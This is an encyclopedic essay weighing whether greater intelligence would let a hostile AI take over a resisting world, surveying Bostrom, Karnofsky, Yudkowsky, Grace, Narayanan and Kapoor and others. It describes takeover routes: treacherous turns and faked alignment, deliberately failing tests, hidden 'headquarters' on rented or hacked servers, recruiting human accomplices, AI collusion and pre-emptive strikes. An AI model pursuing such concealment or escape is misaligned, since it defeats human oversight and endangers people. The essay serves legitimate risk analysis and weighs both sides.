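# Whether greater capability would let an AI system succeed at large-scale hostile goals against a resisting world

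## What the question asks

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a system could do through intelligence alone. Some argue that a sufficiently intelligent system with a harmful aim could overpower humanity. Others think that a more intelligent attacker would still run short of money, machinery, time and helpers, and that people would stop it. The question is how much greater intelligence would raise an AI system's chance of achieving a harmful goal on a worldwide scale when people can notice and fight back.

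An AI system can break into one company's network by finding a single flaw that the company has not yet fixed. To hold every network in the world, it would have to keep control while the owners patch the flaws, pull out the cables and rebuild their machines from backups. A system that can do the first may be able to do the second, but the break-in is poor evidence either way, because the company was not fighting back and the system only had to succeed once.

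### Capability and power

Capability is how well a system performs the tasks that goals require, such as planning, research, hacking and persuasion. Power is the ability to change the world against opposition. Capability contributes to power, but so do resources, access, allies and position, which a system does not get just by being good at tasks.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "affordances" for the range of actions open to an AI. Its extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, and who may be very intelligent and still have no way to act on the world. Few AI systems are in that position. The paper notes that even a system inside a sealed computer environment can influence the people who operate it. Internet access allows more than it might seem to, since the head of an organisation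 could now do the whole job remotely. In principle, then, an AI could be highly capable and have no power. Most of the dispute between the two camps is about how closely power follows capability in practice.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose talking about capability and power instead of "intelligence". They argue that modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate because of their knowledge and tools. They describe the fear as being that growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up hope of stopping capable systems from becoming powerful, so they try to give powerful systems acceptable aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep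 capable systems from becoming powerful.

Intelligence did produce the tools, but this took many people many generations, mostly without anyone trying to stop them. The open question is whether an AI could do something similar quickly and against resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which leaves out resistance. By that definition a bulldozer has considerable power, even though anyone with the ignition key can stop it.

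Power against opposition also depends on how strong the opposition is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this as a gap:

$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

The first term is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*. The second term, which is subtracted from it, is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If AI capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this proves little, because neither term has an agreed unit, a widening gap may still leave the safeguards with a margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula is mostly useful as a reminder that a graph of AI progress shows only the first term.

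A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. This definition covers what the AI is capable of intellectually, but not how much power it would have. Some of the writers Rendall and colleagues survey think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Both sides accept that the AI would be superintelligent but disagree about what it could achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual framing of superintelligence because they think AI should be compared with humans who have AI help. One can accept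 their point without rejecting the concept, since the defenders in any such contest would have AI too.

### How capable systems are in late 2026

AI is already superhuman in some fields, but not in many others. AI programs beat all humans at Go, according to Bengio and colleagues. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security patches that had not yet reached users. Much of the recent work concerns agents, AI systems that use tools to take many steps towards a goal without a human directing each step. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test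 of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave models its staff's regular work, the leading models scored 65% on average. A follow-up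 with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls AI ability "jagged", often expert but in places well behind people. He considers only intellectual work at a computer, whereas an attempt on the whole world would also involve a great deal of dealing with the physical world and with other people.

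### Four outcomes

Writers on AI risk use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both believers and sceptics do this. This section separates four outcomes, in rough order of difficulty.

1. Local damage: harm to an organisation, a city or an industry that the rest of the world can repair.
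2. Mass-casualty catastrophe: deaths on the scale of a great war or pandemic, after which most people and many institutions are still there.
3. Takeover: AI systems hold decisive control and humanity cannot take it back.
4. Extinction: no human is left alive.

"Takeover" needs the most careful definition, because official documents mostly use the broader term "loss of control". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses a definition in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two cases separately. Only the impossible case is a takeover. If governments could regain control by shutting down data centres and power grids for a month, the attempt failed, even if the expense was terrible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively cede control to AI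 systems. A slow handover that nobody resists may be a serious danger, but this question is about a takeover that people resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, describes the position from which a takeover would follow.

The list is only roughly in order. A takeover need not kill many people, and for a while it might depend on keeping them alive. Bengio and colleagues observe that a rogue AI without good enough robots would still need human labour, which it would have to get by paying people or by influencing leaders and the public. Extinction could in principle come from a process that nobody, including the AI, controls. Sienicki and Sienicki add an outcome between the numbered ones, in which civilisation collapses permanently but some people survive.

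Evidence about one outcome does not establish another. The Firefox test is evidence about local damage. Mass death would require further steps, and each would need its own evidence. Extinction would require still more, since people live scattered across the world in very different circumstances. Anyone who claims that an AI system could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist. Even if someone showed that killing every last human is close to impossible, we would know little more about the chance of a takeover, because a takeover can leave nearly everyone alive.

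### Whether the target knows

The target is whoever would resist, whether a company, a state, or most of humanity. An unaware target does not know of the attempt, an alert target suspects one, and a countering target is acting to stop it. A countermeasure is anything the target does to prevent, detect, stop or recover from the attempt. Gruetzemacher takes a similar sequence from computer security, where defenders detect an incident, verify it and then respond. Some incidents might move faster than people can make decisions, so that an alert target never starts countering. Different parts of the world can also be in different states at the same time, as when one firm's engineers are unplugging servers while a neighboring government is still unaware.

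These states matter because only some plans need secrecy. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than humanity would do best to hide its goals and behave well until it was strong enough to act, which people in the field call a "treacherous turn". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise describe a system that can gain power later by faking good aims during training. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973 and notes that few warning signs would leave little chance to prevent it.

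A secret plan fails if it is exposed, and a long plan has many chances of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has 100 steps and each has a 2% chance of being noticed. The chance that nobody notices any of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A more capable system that cut the risk per step to 0.5% would raise that chance to about 61%. Greater capability could therefore help a secret plan enormously, provided it makes each step harder to notice. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because one odd event makes people look harder at everything else.

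A plan that can survive discovery can still fail if people take away the attacker's computers, electricity and supplies. Stealth does little to protect them once the conflict is open. The outcome then depends on which side runs out of resources first and how fast each can repair its losses. Tests of whether a model can slip past a monitor therefore provide hardly any evidence about open conflict, though they are informative about secret plans.

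Greater capability might also remove a system's need for secrecy, which would change the kind of contest as well as its chances of success. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that expects its developers to replace it may act early, without being certain that its plan will work. A failed early attempt would at least alert the target.

### Whose goal it is

A hostile goal is one whose pursuit seriously harms people who would resist it if they knew, no matter who set the goal. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to disaster in the literature. In one, people misuse AI or have accidents with it. In the other, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. For this question, a misaligned AI and an AI used by a malicious person face the same problem because both must achieve a harmful goal while others try to stop them.

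A malicious person and a misaligned AI system may start with different resources and in different positions. The person has a legal identity, a bank account and a body, but the police can arrest them. A misaligned system inside an AI company might start with far better access to computers but no body. These are differences in power, and they do not change the question.

Whether an AI would ever have such a goal is a separate matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things that would together allow a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The question here takes the propensity as given. In terms of probability:

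$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The question is how an AI system's chance of succeeding, if it attempts a large-scale hostile goal, changes as its capability rises. People often quote only the overall chance of disaster, which also depends on how likely an attempt is. One person who puts that overall chance at 10% may believe that an attempt is unlikely but would always succeed, while another may believe that an attempt is certain but would fail nine times in ten. They should want quite different precautions.

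### What could count as evidence

Nobody can run the full experiment, so all the evidence is indirect. Much of it is argument about what intelligence has done for humans and about the limits set by physics, time and other people. Formal models express some of these arguments as equations, and their results depend heavily on the assumptions. Skill's ability to make up for a handicap can be measured cleanly in games such as chess at odds, where the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, but games have fixed rules, unlike the world. In history, small groups have conquered large societies or tried to kill vast numbers of people, but no attacker has been cleverer than every human.

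Controlled trials measure particular abilities, including uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with AI help. Real incidents show what happened when defenders had no warning and were not role-playing, though so far only on a small scale. Feasibility studies examine what it would physically take to kill everyone, and studies of countermeasures examine what the world could do about an attack if warned. Surveys record what experts believe, but they rarely separate the chance of an attempt from the chance that it would succeed, because most cover the overall risk of disaster.

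## Arguments that greater intelligence would prevail

The case that a highly capable AI would win rests mostly on argument. Some philosophers find the conclusion plausible with little argument. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to, and cite Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in support. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the debate over AI risk into chains of premises, gives a slightly longer version. In that version, AI surpasses human intelligence, and a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it, bargain with it or contest it, and they end up at its mercy. Writers have tried in several ways to support the step that matters here, from superior intelligence to humans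 losing any contest.

### The species comparison

The most familiar support comes from other animals.

1. Humans dominate animals that are stronger and faster than they are.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans by a wide margin.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could dominate humans.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) makes the argument by analogy with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. In his account, a fairly small improvement in the brain let humans accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next, and they came to appropriate, by one estimate, 24% of the planet's biological production. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, chimpanzees would lose a war with humans even if they all banded together and matched humans in number. Rendall and colleagues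 compare people who hope to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

The claim that intelligence explains human dominance is the argument's weak point. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) concedes that lions would beat a lone person with nothing to build from. Humans beat lions with spears, fire and rifles, which they got from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about old brains and new tools applies here too. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, suggested that humans owe their power to their ability to store and pass on information rather than to general intelligence. The post also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noted that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, with no comparable gain in power. Davis wondered whether a superintelligence might be to humans as an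 elephant is to a mouse, which does very well despite its much smaller brain.

The usual reply is that an AI would start with existing human culture, including the internet, the factories and several billion people to talk to. The *FAQ* gives this answer to the problem of the lions. AI systems might also be better at culture than people are. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) notes that if millions of AI workers learned from their jobs and shared the results, they could accumulate knowledge much faster than humans. Bostrom thinks an AI could cooperate with itself better than any company does, because its parts need not have private interests.

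This answers the culture objection, but it changes the argument. The claim is now that intelligence prevails when combined with access to human civilisation, and people control much of that access. The animals in the comparison also never understood that they were in a contest. Gorillas never worked out where bullets came from, so they could not try to stop the supply, whereas people already know what an AI runs on. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that a large gap in intelligence brings great power over a target that is unaware of the threat, but it is much weaker evidence about a target that fights back.

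### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom also tries to describe how software could come to control the world. He lists six strategically important kinds of task, and says an AI that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". He uses these categories instead of measures of intelligence because, he remarks, if we found that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do.

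| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design |
| Strategising | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruit supporters, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, hijack infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems |
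| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

The argument depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". As *Superintelligence 8* interprets the book, an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. This makes part of the conclusion true by definition, because being able to overcome intelligent opposition is part of what having the strategising superpower means. Proponents still need to show that an AI could get so far ahead while people were trying to stop it.

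Bostrom's main reason for expecting this is that one superpower can lead to the others. An AI that excels at AI research can give itself the social skills it lacks. One that excels at strategy can arrange for human engineers to do the improving, for instance by making itself the system they concentrate on. The book models the speed of improvement with a simple equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

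Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the quality-weighted effort going into its design, and *R* is its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Once the AI does much of its own design work, *O* rises with *I*. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months, and the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. Once the AI contributes as much as all the humans, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of that point. If instead the AI does all the work and recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, *I* cancels out and the system improves at a constant rate, with no explosion. Bostrom concedes that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves in the range that matters.

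Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can help improve itself. Second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and its capability increases rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, acting docile while it gets onto the internet, acquires money and finds people or robots to do physical work. Bostrom thinks one pliable accomplice would probably be enough. Fourth, when it no longer needs secrecy, it acts in the open, perhaps starting with a strike that kills everyone who could oppose it.

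Bostrom assumes in this scenario that the AI has no peers, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In six technology races of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to multiple-warhead missiles, the runner-up was between one and 60 months behind. A lead of a few months could be decisive if progress speeds up towards the end. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to an AI that drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When it finishes, a rival on the same schedule that started six months later is still three months away from an AI that drives its own improvement.

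The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that all this depends on a rapid and unexpected jump in capability. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the same reading group, he considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. It would be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would still account for only a modest fraction of world output at 10,000 times. Christiano thought it more likely that someone would confiscate such a team's assets by force than that the team would get away with plundering everyone else's.

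Another commenter answered that an AI would not need half the world economy if it could take control of something smaller but more useful to it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. But this too depends on surprise, since governments that saw it coming would be unlikely to leave the company alone.

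Bostrom distinguishes power over nature from power over other agents. An AI that faced no intelligent opposition could eventually develop whatever abilities it lacked, provided it started above some fairly low threshold. If it has opponents, its success depends on how its capabilities compare with theirs. The claim that having one superpower lets an AI gain the rest is convincing when the AI is unopposed, but in a contest the claim holds only if the AI pulls ahead faster than people can copy it, steal from it or shut it down.

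### Predicting the winner without the moves

Anyone who asks exactly how an AI would win is likely to hear that nobody can know, and that it does not matter. AISafety.info makes the point with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If you could reliably predict the moves that Carlsen would use to beat you, you would be just as good, yet you can still predict that you will lose. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

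1. A superintelligence would be better than humans at finding strategies that work.
2. The world offers an enormous number of strategies, including strong ones that no human has found.
3. In a conflict, the side that is better at finding strategies tends to win.
4. So a superintelligence would probably win, by means that humans cannot specify in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares hold a very strong form of this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat humanity's defeat by a more intelligent AI as about as obvious as a person's defeat by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Kraus (2025) was less sure in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

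Proponents sometimes offer a concrete plan. In one of Yudkowsky's, which Bostrom retells, the AI learns to design proteins and emails orders to laboratories that make DNA to specification. It then uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom notes that a human thought of this plan, and says any such scenario gives only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Proving the plan unworkable would therefore not refute the argument, which makes the argument hard to test.

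AISafety.info says this reasoning applies only where there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. In noughts and crosses, for example, the space is so small that a careful child can draw against any opponent. AISafety.info adds that the real world is complex enough, which is true, but a large space does not guarantee that a winning strategy is available. Chess has a vast space of strategies, yet a grandmaster with only a king left cannot beat a king and queen. Strong undiscovered strategies have to be open to the AI from its actual starting position, and they have to work before people can respond. Complexity also makes the results of any plan harder to foresee, for the AI as well as for its victims.

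A more basic objection is that no AI has a record of taking over a world, whereas people expect Carlsen to win at chess because he has a long record of winning the same game under the same rules.

Proponents reply with the history of technology, in which people have kept discovering powerful things that their predecessors could not have imagined. The *FAQ* observes that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. Rendall and colleagues give the example of viruses, which killed people even when they were hard to conceive of, before modern medicine. This is a fair reason to believe that undiscovered strategies exist, but not that they mostly favour the attacker. There may be undiscovered defences as well, and defenders with AI of their own would be searching for them.

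### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat civilisation without being superintelligent. He assumes that each AI can do only what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, but that the AIs rival humanity in numbers and resources and coordinate against us. If another planet held a huge and growing population of skilled people who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, everyone would be worried, and Karnofsky thinks a population of AIs deserves the same reaction.

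The numbers come from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train, and that one copy takes 10^14 operations per second to run:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

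The amount of computation used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If training took only three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once. The estimate scales with its inputs, so if each copy needed ten times as much computation to run, the 300 million would fall to about 30 million. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow as they earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

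More recent estimates make large numbers of AI workers look realistic. In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It compared how much text OpenAI's models could process in a day with how much a person processes during working hours, and counted only tasks that the models could already do. Dividing the hardware's computing power by a guess at that of a human brain gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year. Copies could also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that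 the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

It is less clear what that many copies could achieve. Three hundred million is a little less than the population of the United States, which has land, an army and nuclear weapons but still cannot dictate to the rest of the world. The estimates are also of how many copies the owner of the hardware could run, whereas hostile copies would have to run on machines that belong to people, who can switch them off.

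Karnofsky argues that the AIs would look for a "headquarters" safe from shutdown. They could win over human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and property in their own names. Or they could tamper with a company's systems so that its servers appeared to be working for the company. A headquarters could then grow until attacking it no longer seemed worth the losses, as with many small countries today. Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this, because a single escaped copy could multiply on computers it rented or hacked.

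These scenarios are speculative, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Criminals do rent servers under false names, but they don't have to hide anything the size of an army. In this argument, the AIs don't need genius, but they do need secrecy and coordination, and Karnofsky simply assumes they would coordinate. Capability still matters, since more capable AIs would presumably hide and coordinate better.

### Waiting until resistance is useless

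The argument from concealment is meant to explain why nobody would stop the AI while it gained power. It rests on the treacherous turn, in which the AI hides its hostility until opposition no longer matters, so people become aware of it too late. Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a test is therefore little reassurance, because friendly and hostile systems both have reason to behave well there. A hostile system might also deliberately fail harder tests to seem less capable. Engineers could find over years of experience that smarter systems are safer, until this stops being true. In one variation, an AI lets its makers shut it down in a way that leaves them with misplaced confidence in its successor, which has similar goals.

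IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that spends decades making people dependent on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions. Swoboda and colleagues note that if a superintelligence were deeply embedded in power grids and financial networks, trying to shut it down could cause widespread disruption. People might then be fully aware of the threat and still be unwilling to act against it because of the disruption.

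A hostile AI has to be good at hiding before it does anything people would notice, but clumsier systems with the same tendencies will probably come first, and people will catch some of them. Karnofsky accepts that there would be scattered incidents of AIs stealing or lying, but doubts that the world would stop using AI because of them. Human revolutions also have warning signs before people suddenly start fighting. Karnofsky's view is plausible, but it is a guess about how people would react, which the AI's capability does not determine.

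A plan is also harder to keep secret when more copies are involved. Suppose each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies has a one in 100 million chance of exposing the plan in a given year. The chance that none exposes it that year is about *e*^−3, or 5%. Bostrom would answer that an AI has no disgruntled employees for its rivals to bribe. But its copies can still make mistakes, and because they are so alike, a test that exposes one may expose them all.

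Waiting is safe for a hostile AI only if no stronger rival appears in the meantime. Bostrom's scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the AI has no peers. If it does have peers, they may overtake it while it waits, or detect it and warn people. In a 2007 talk, quoted by a commenter under Grace's post, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro hoped that AIs could monitor one another, since humans will probably be too slow to do it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so there is plenty of hardware that other systems could run on or that a hostile one could try to capture.

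Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments offers no protection if their AIs side with each other against humans. Such an alliance would be hard to form, because AIs built by different organisations, perhaps with quite different goals, would have to find each other and agree on a plan without any of them informing the humans, who might reward an informer generously. Fear could also start a conflict sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people worry that AI will gain the upper hand, AI expects that people may try to shut it down, and each has an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

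## Arguments that the world limits what intelligence can do

Most arguments that an AI would prevail assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could get whatever else it needed, including money, allies, machinery and time. Sceptics think some of these are hard to get through intelligence alone, however great it is. They describe several limits, each of which would block some hostile goals but not others.

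### Money, trust and position

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to what other people worked out over generations. Someone twice as clever as Bob could buy more of the technology available to everyone, but not technology that is twice as good. Grace argues that to make better weapons than a society can, an AI would have to outdo its members' combined efforts, which is much harder than outdoing the cleverest of them. The Manhattan Project, for example, took 100,000 people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

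How much people get from society also depends on how others treat them. An AI may have no property, vote or legal rights, and its earnings may go to its owner. People cannot check its goals, so they have reason to distrust it and might give an important job to a less able person or a simpler program. Grace doubts that intelligence reliably makes up for such disadvantages. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace also points out that Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

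These comparisons are between individual humans, who all think at similar speeds and cannot copy themselves. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. Grace thinks a set of AI systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but a set as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. The argument is therefore strongest against a quick takeover by a few systems that are somewhat cleverer than people.

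Other people can also ruin a plan without trying to resist it. Adam Elkus's New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* calls this "friction", a term from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin had an army and secret services, but informants, spies and officers passed on what their superiors wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. An AI that worked through human accomplices would have the same problem, because they might lie to it, steal its money or botch the job. It could hire several people for each task and compare their reports, but then more people would know enough to expose it. Elkus also mentions the public health agencies that failed to get many Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The same agencies might have to organise the response to a biological attack, so friction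 could hinder the defenders too.

Friction and a lack of legal standing would most hinder an AI trying to take control of governments, because it would need many people to cooperate for years. They would hardly hinder an AI that only needed to break into computers, or a human attacker who already had a bank account and a laboratory.

### Room for improvement

The best possible performance at a task may be only slightly better than what people manage now. Grace calls the gap between the two "headroom". Forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be, so a superintelligent designer could not make one twice as good. Mental arithmetic has far more headroom, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads, and so does any work where the main delay is thinking.

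Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has little room to outperform humans in some of the abilities it would need for a takeover. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance that no amount of skill can remove. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The phrase "against their own interests" matters because subjects in persuasion tests usually have little at stake, while an attacker might need someone to risk prison. In one set of tests the essay describes, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others risked giving up a £20 bonus to charity.

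The group that wrote AI 2027 replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 is usually far less skilled than the most skilled person in a city of a million. Researchers found "superforecasters" who outperformed the professional pundits an observer in 1980 might have taken for the upper limit of forecasting, and teams of superforecasters did better still. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. It grants that forecasting is probably closer to its limit than energy generation is, for example.

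This reply counters the claim that humans are exactly at the limit, but the sceptics only need humans to be close to it. Superforecasters clearly outperformed pundits, yet they still get many elections wrong. A small advantage can still matter a lot in a contest. Grace notes that extra skill keeps helping in competitive tasks, because success depends on being better than the opponent. If both sides are near the limit, however, neither can get far ahead by thinking, and the advantage goes to the side with more resources, which at the start would be humanity.

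If AI systems have little room to surpass humans at persuasion, that would block plans that depend on turning huge numbers of people against their own interests, but it would not block hacking. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan.

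### How far ahead anyone can see

There is a mathematical reason to expect little headroom in long-range prediction. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the error at the start, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it grows, and $\delta(t)$ is the error after time *t*. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a size $\Delta$, it lasts for a time

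$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so huge improvements in measurement extend it only a little. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The gain is even smaller for real weather, where the smallest disturbances grow fastest. A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the model and get more out of the existing data, but after that it would need better instruments.

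Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for politics or war, so applying the formula to them is only an analogy. As with the weather, small events in a society can have large consequences. Societies may be even harder to predict than the weather, because people change their behaviour when they learn that someone is trying to predict it.

However, an AI might not need to predict far ahead. If it watched the results of its actions, it would need to predict only as far as its next correction, and a fast system could make corrections often. It could also favour things that are useful in almost any future, such as money and spare copies of itself. And it could make its surroundings more predictable, as a general does by destroying a bridge so that the enemy has only one route.

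Chaos is therefore most serious for an intricate secret plan that takes years and depends on particular people reacting in particular ways. Such a plan would need many corrections, and people might notice any of them. Chaos affects a quick attack much less. Someone who releases a dangerous virus cannot predict exactly how it will spread but may not care, though an attacker that wants to be in charge afterwards would have to care much more.

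### Opponents with AI tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that people resisting a futuristic AI would have futuristic AI too, whereas takeover stories often pit such an AI against the people of today. An AI with short-term goals produces things that people can judge on their own merits, such as a computer program or a design for a bridge. An AI with long-term goals, such as running a country well or taking over the world, needs a strategy that people can judge only after it has played out. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI with long-term goals, but they argue that its opponents would have AI systems with short-term goals working as engineers, hackers and advisers.

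Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with AI engineers but a human chief executive. They think the superhuman chief executive would not be much better than the human one, because the world becomes too unpredictable at long range for brilliant strategy to help much. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above the average, yet earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

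The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence. Medical schools select for academic ability more strictly than company boards do, and the data cover only human levels of intelligence. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, starting at about 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees. This suggests that intelligence helps with larger jobs, although other qualities clearly matter too.

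Two readers raised further objections in the comments. One pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked, so it would not matter if most brilliant strategies failed. The other argued that scientists and engineers also plan for the long term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If good engineering needs that kind of planning, people may end up giving long-term goals to the AI systems they rely on for defence.

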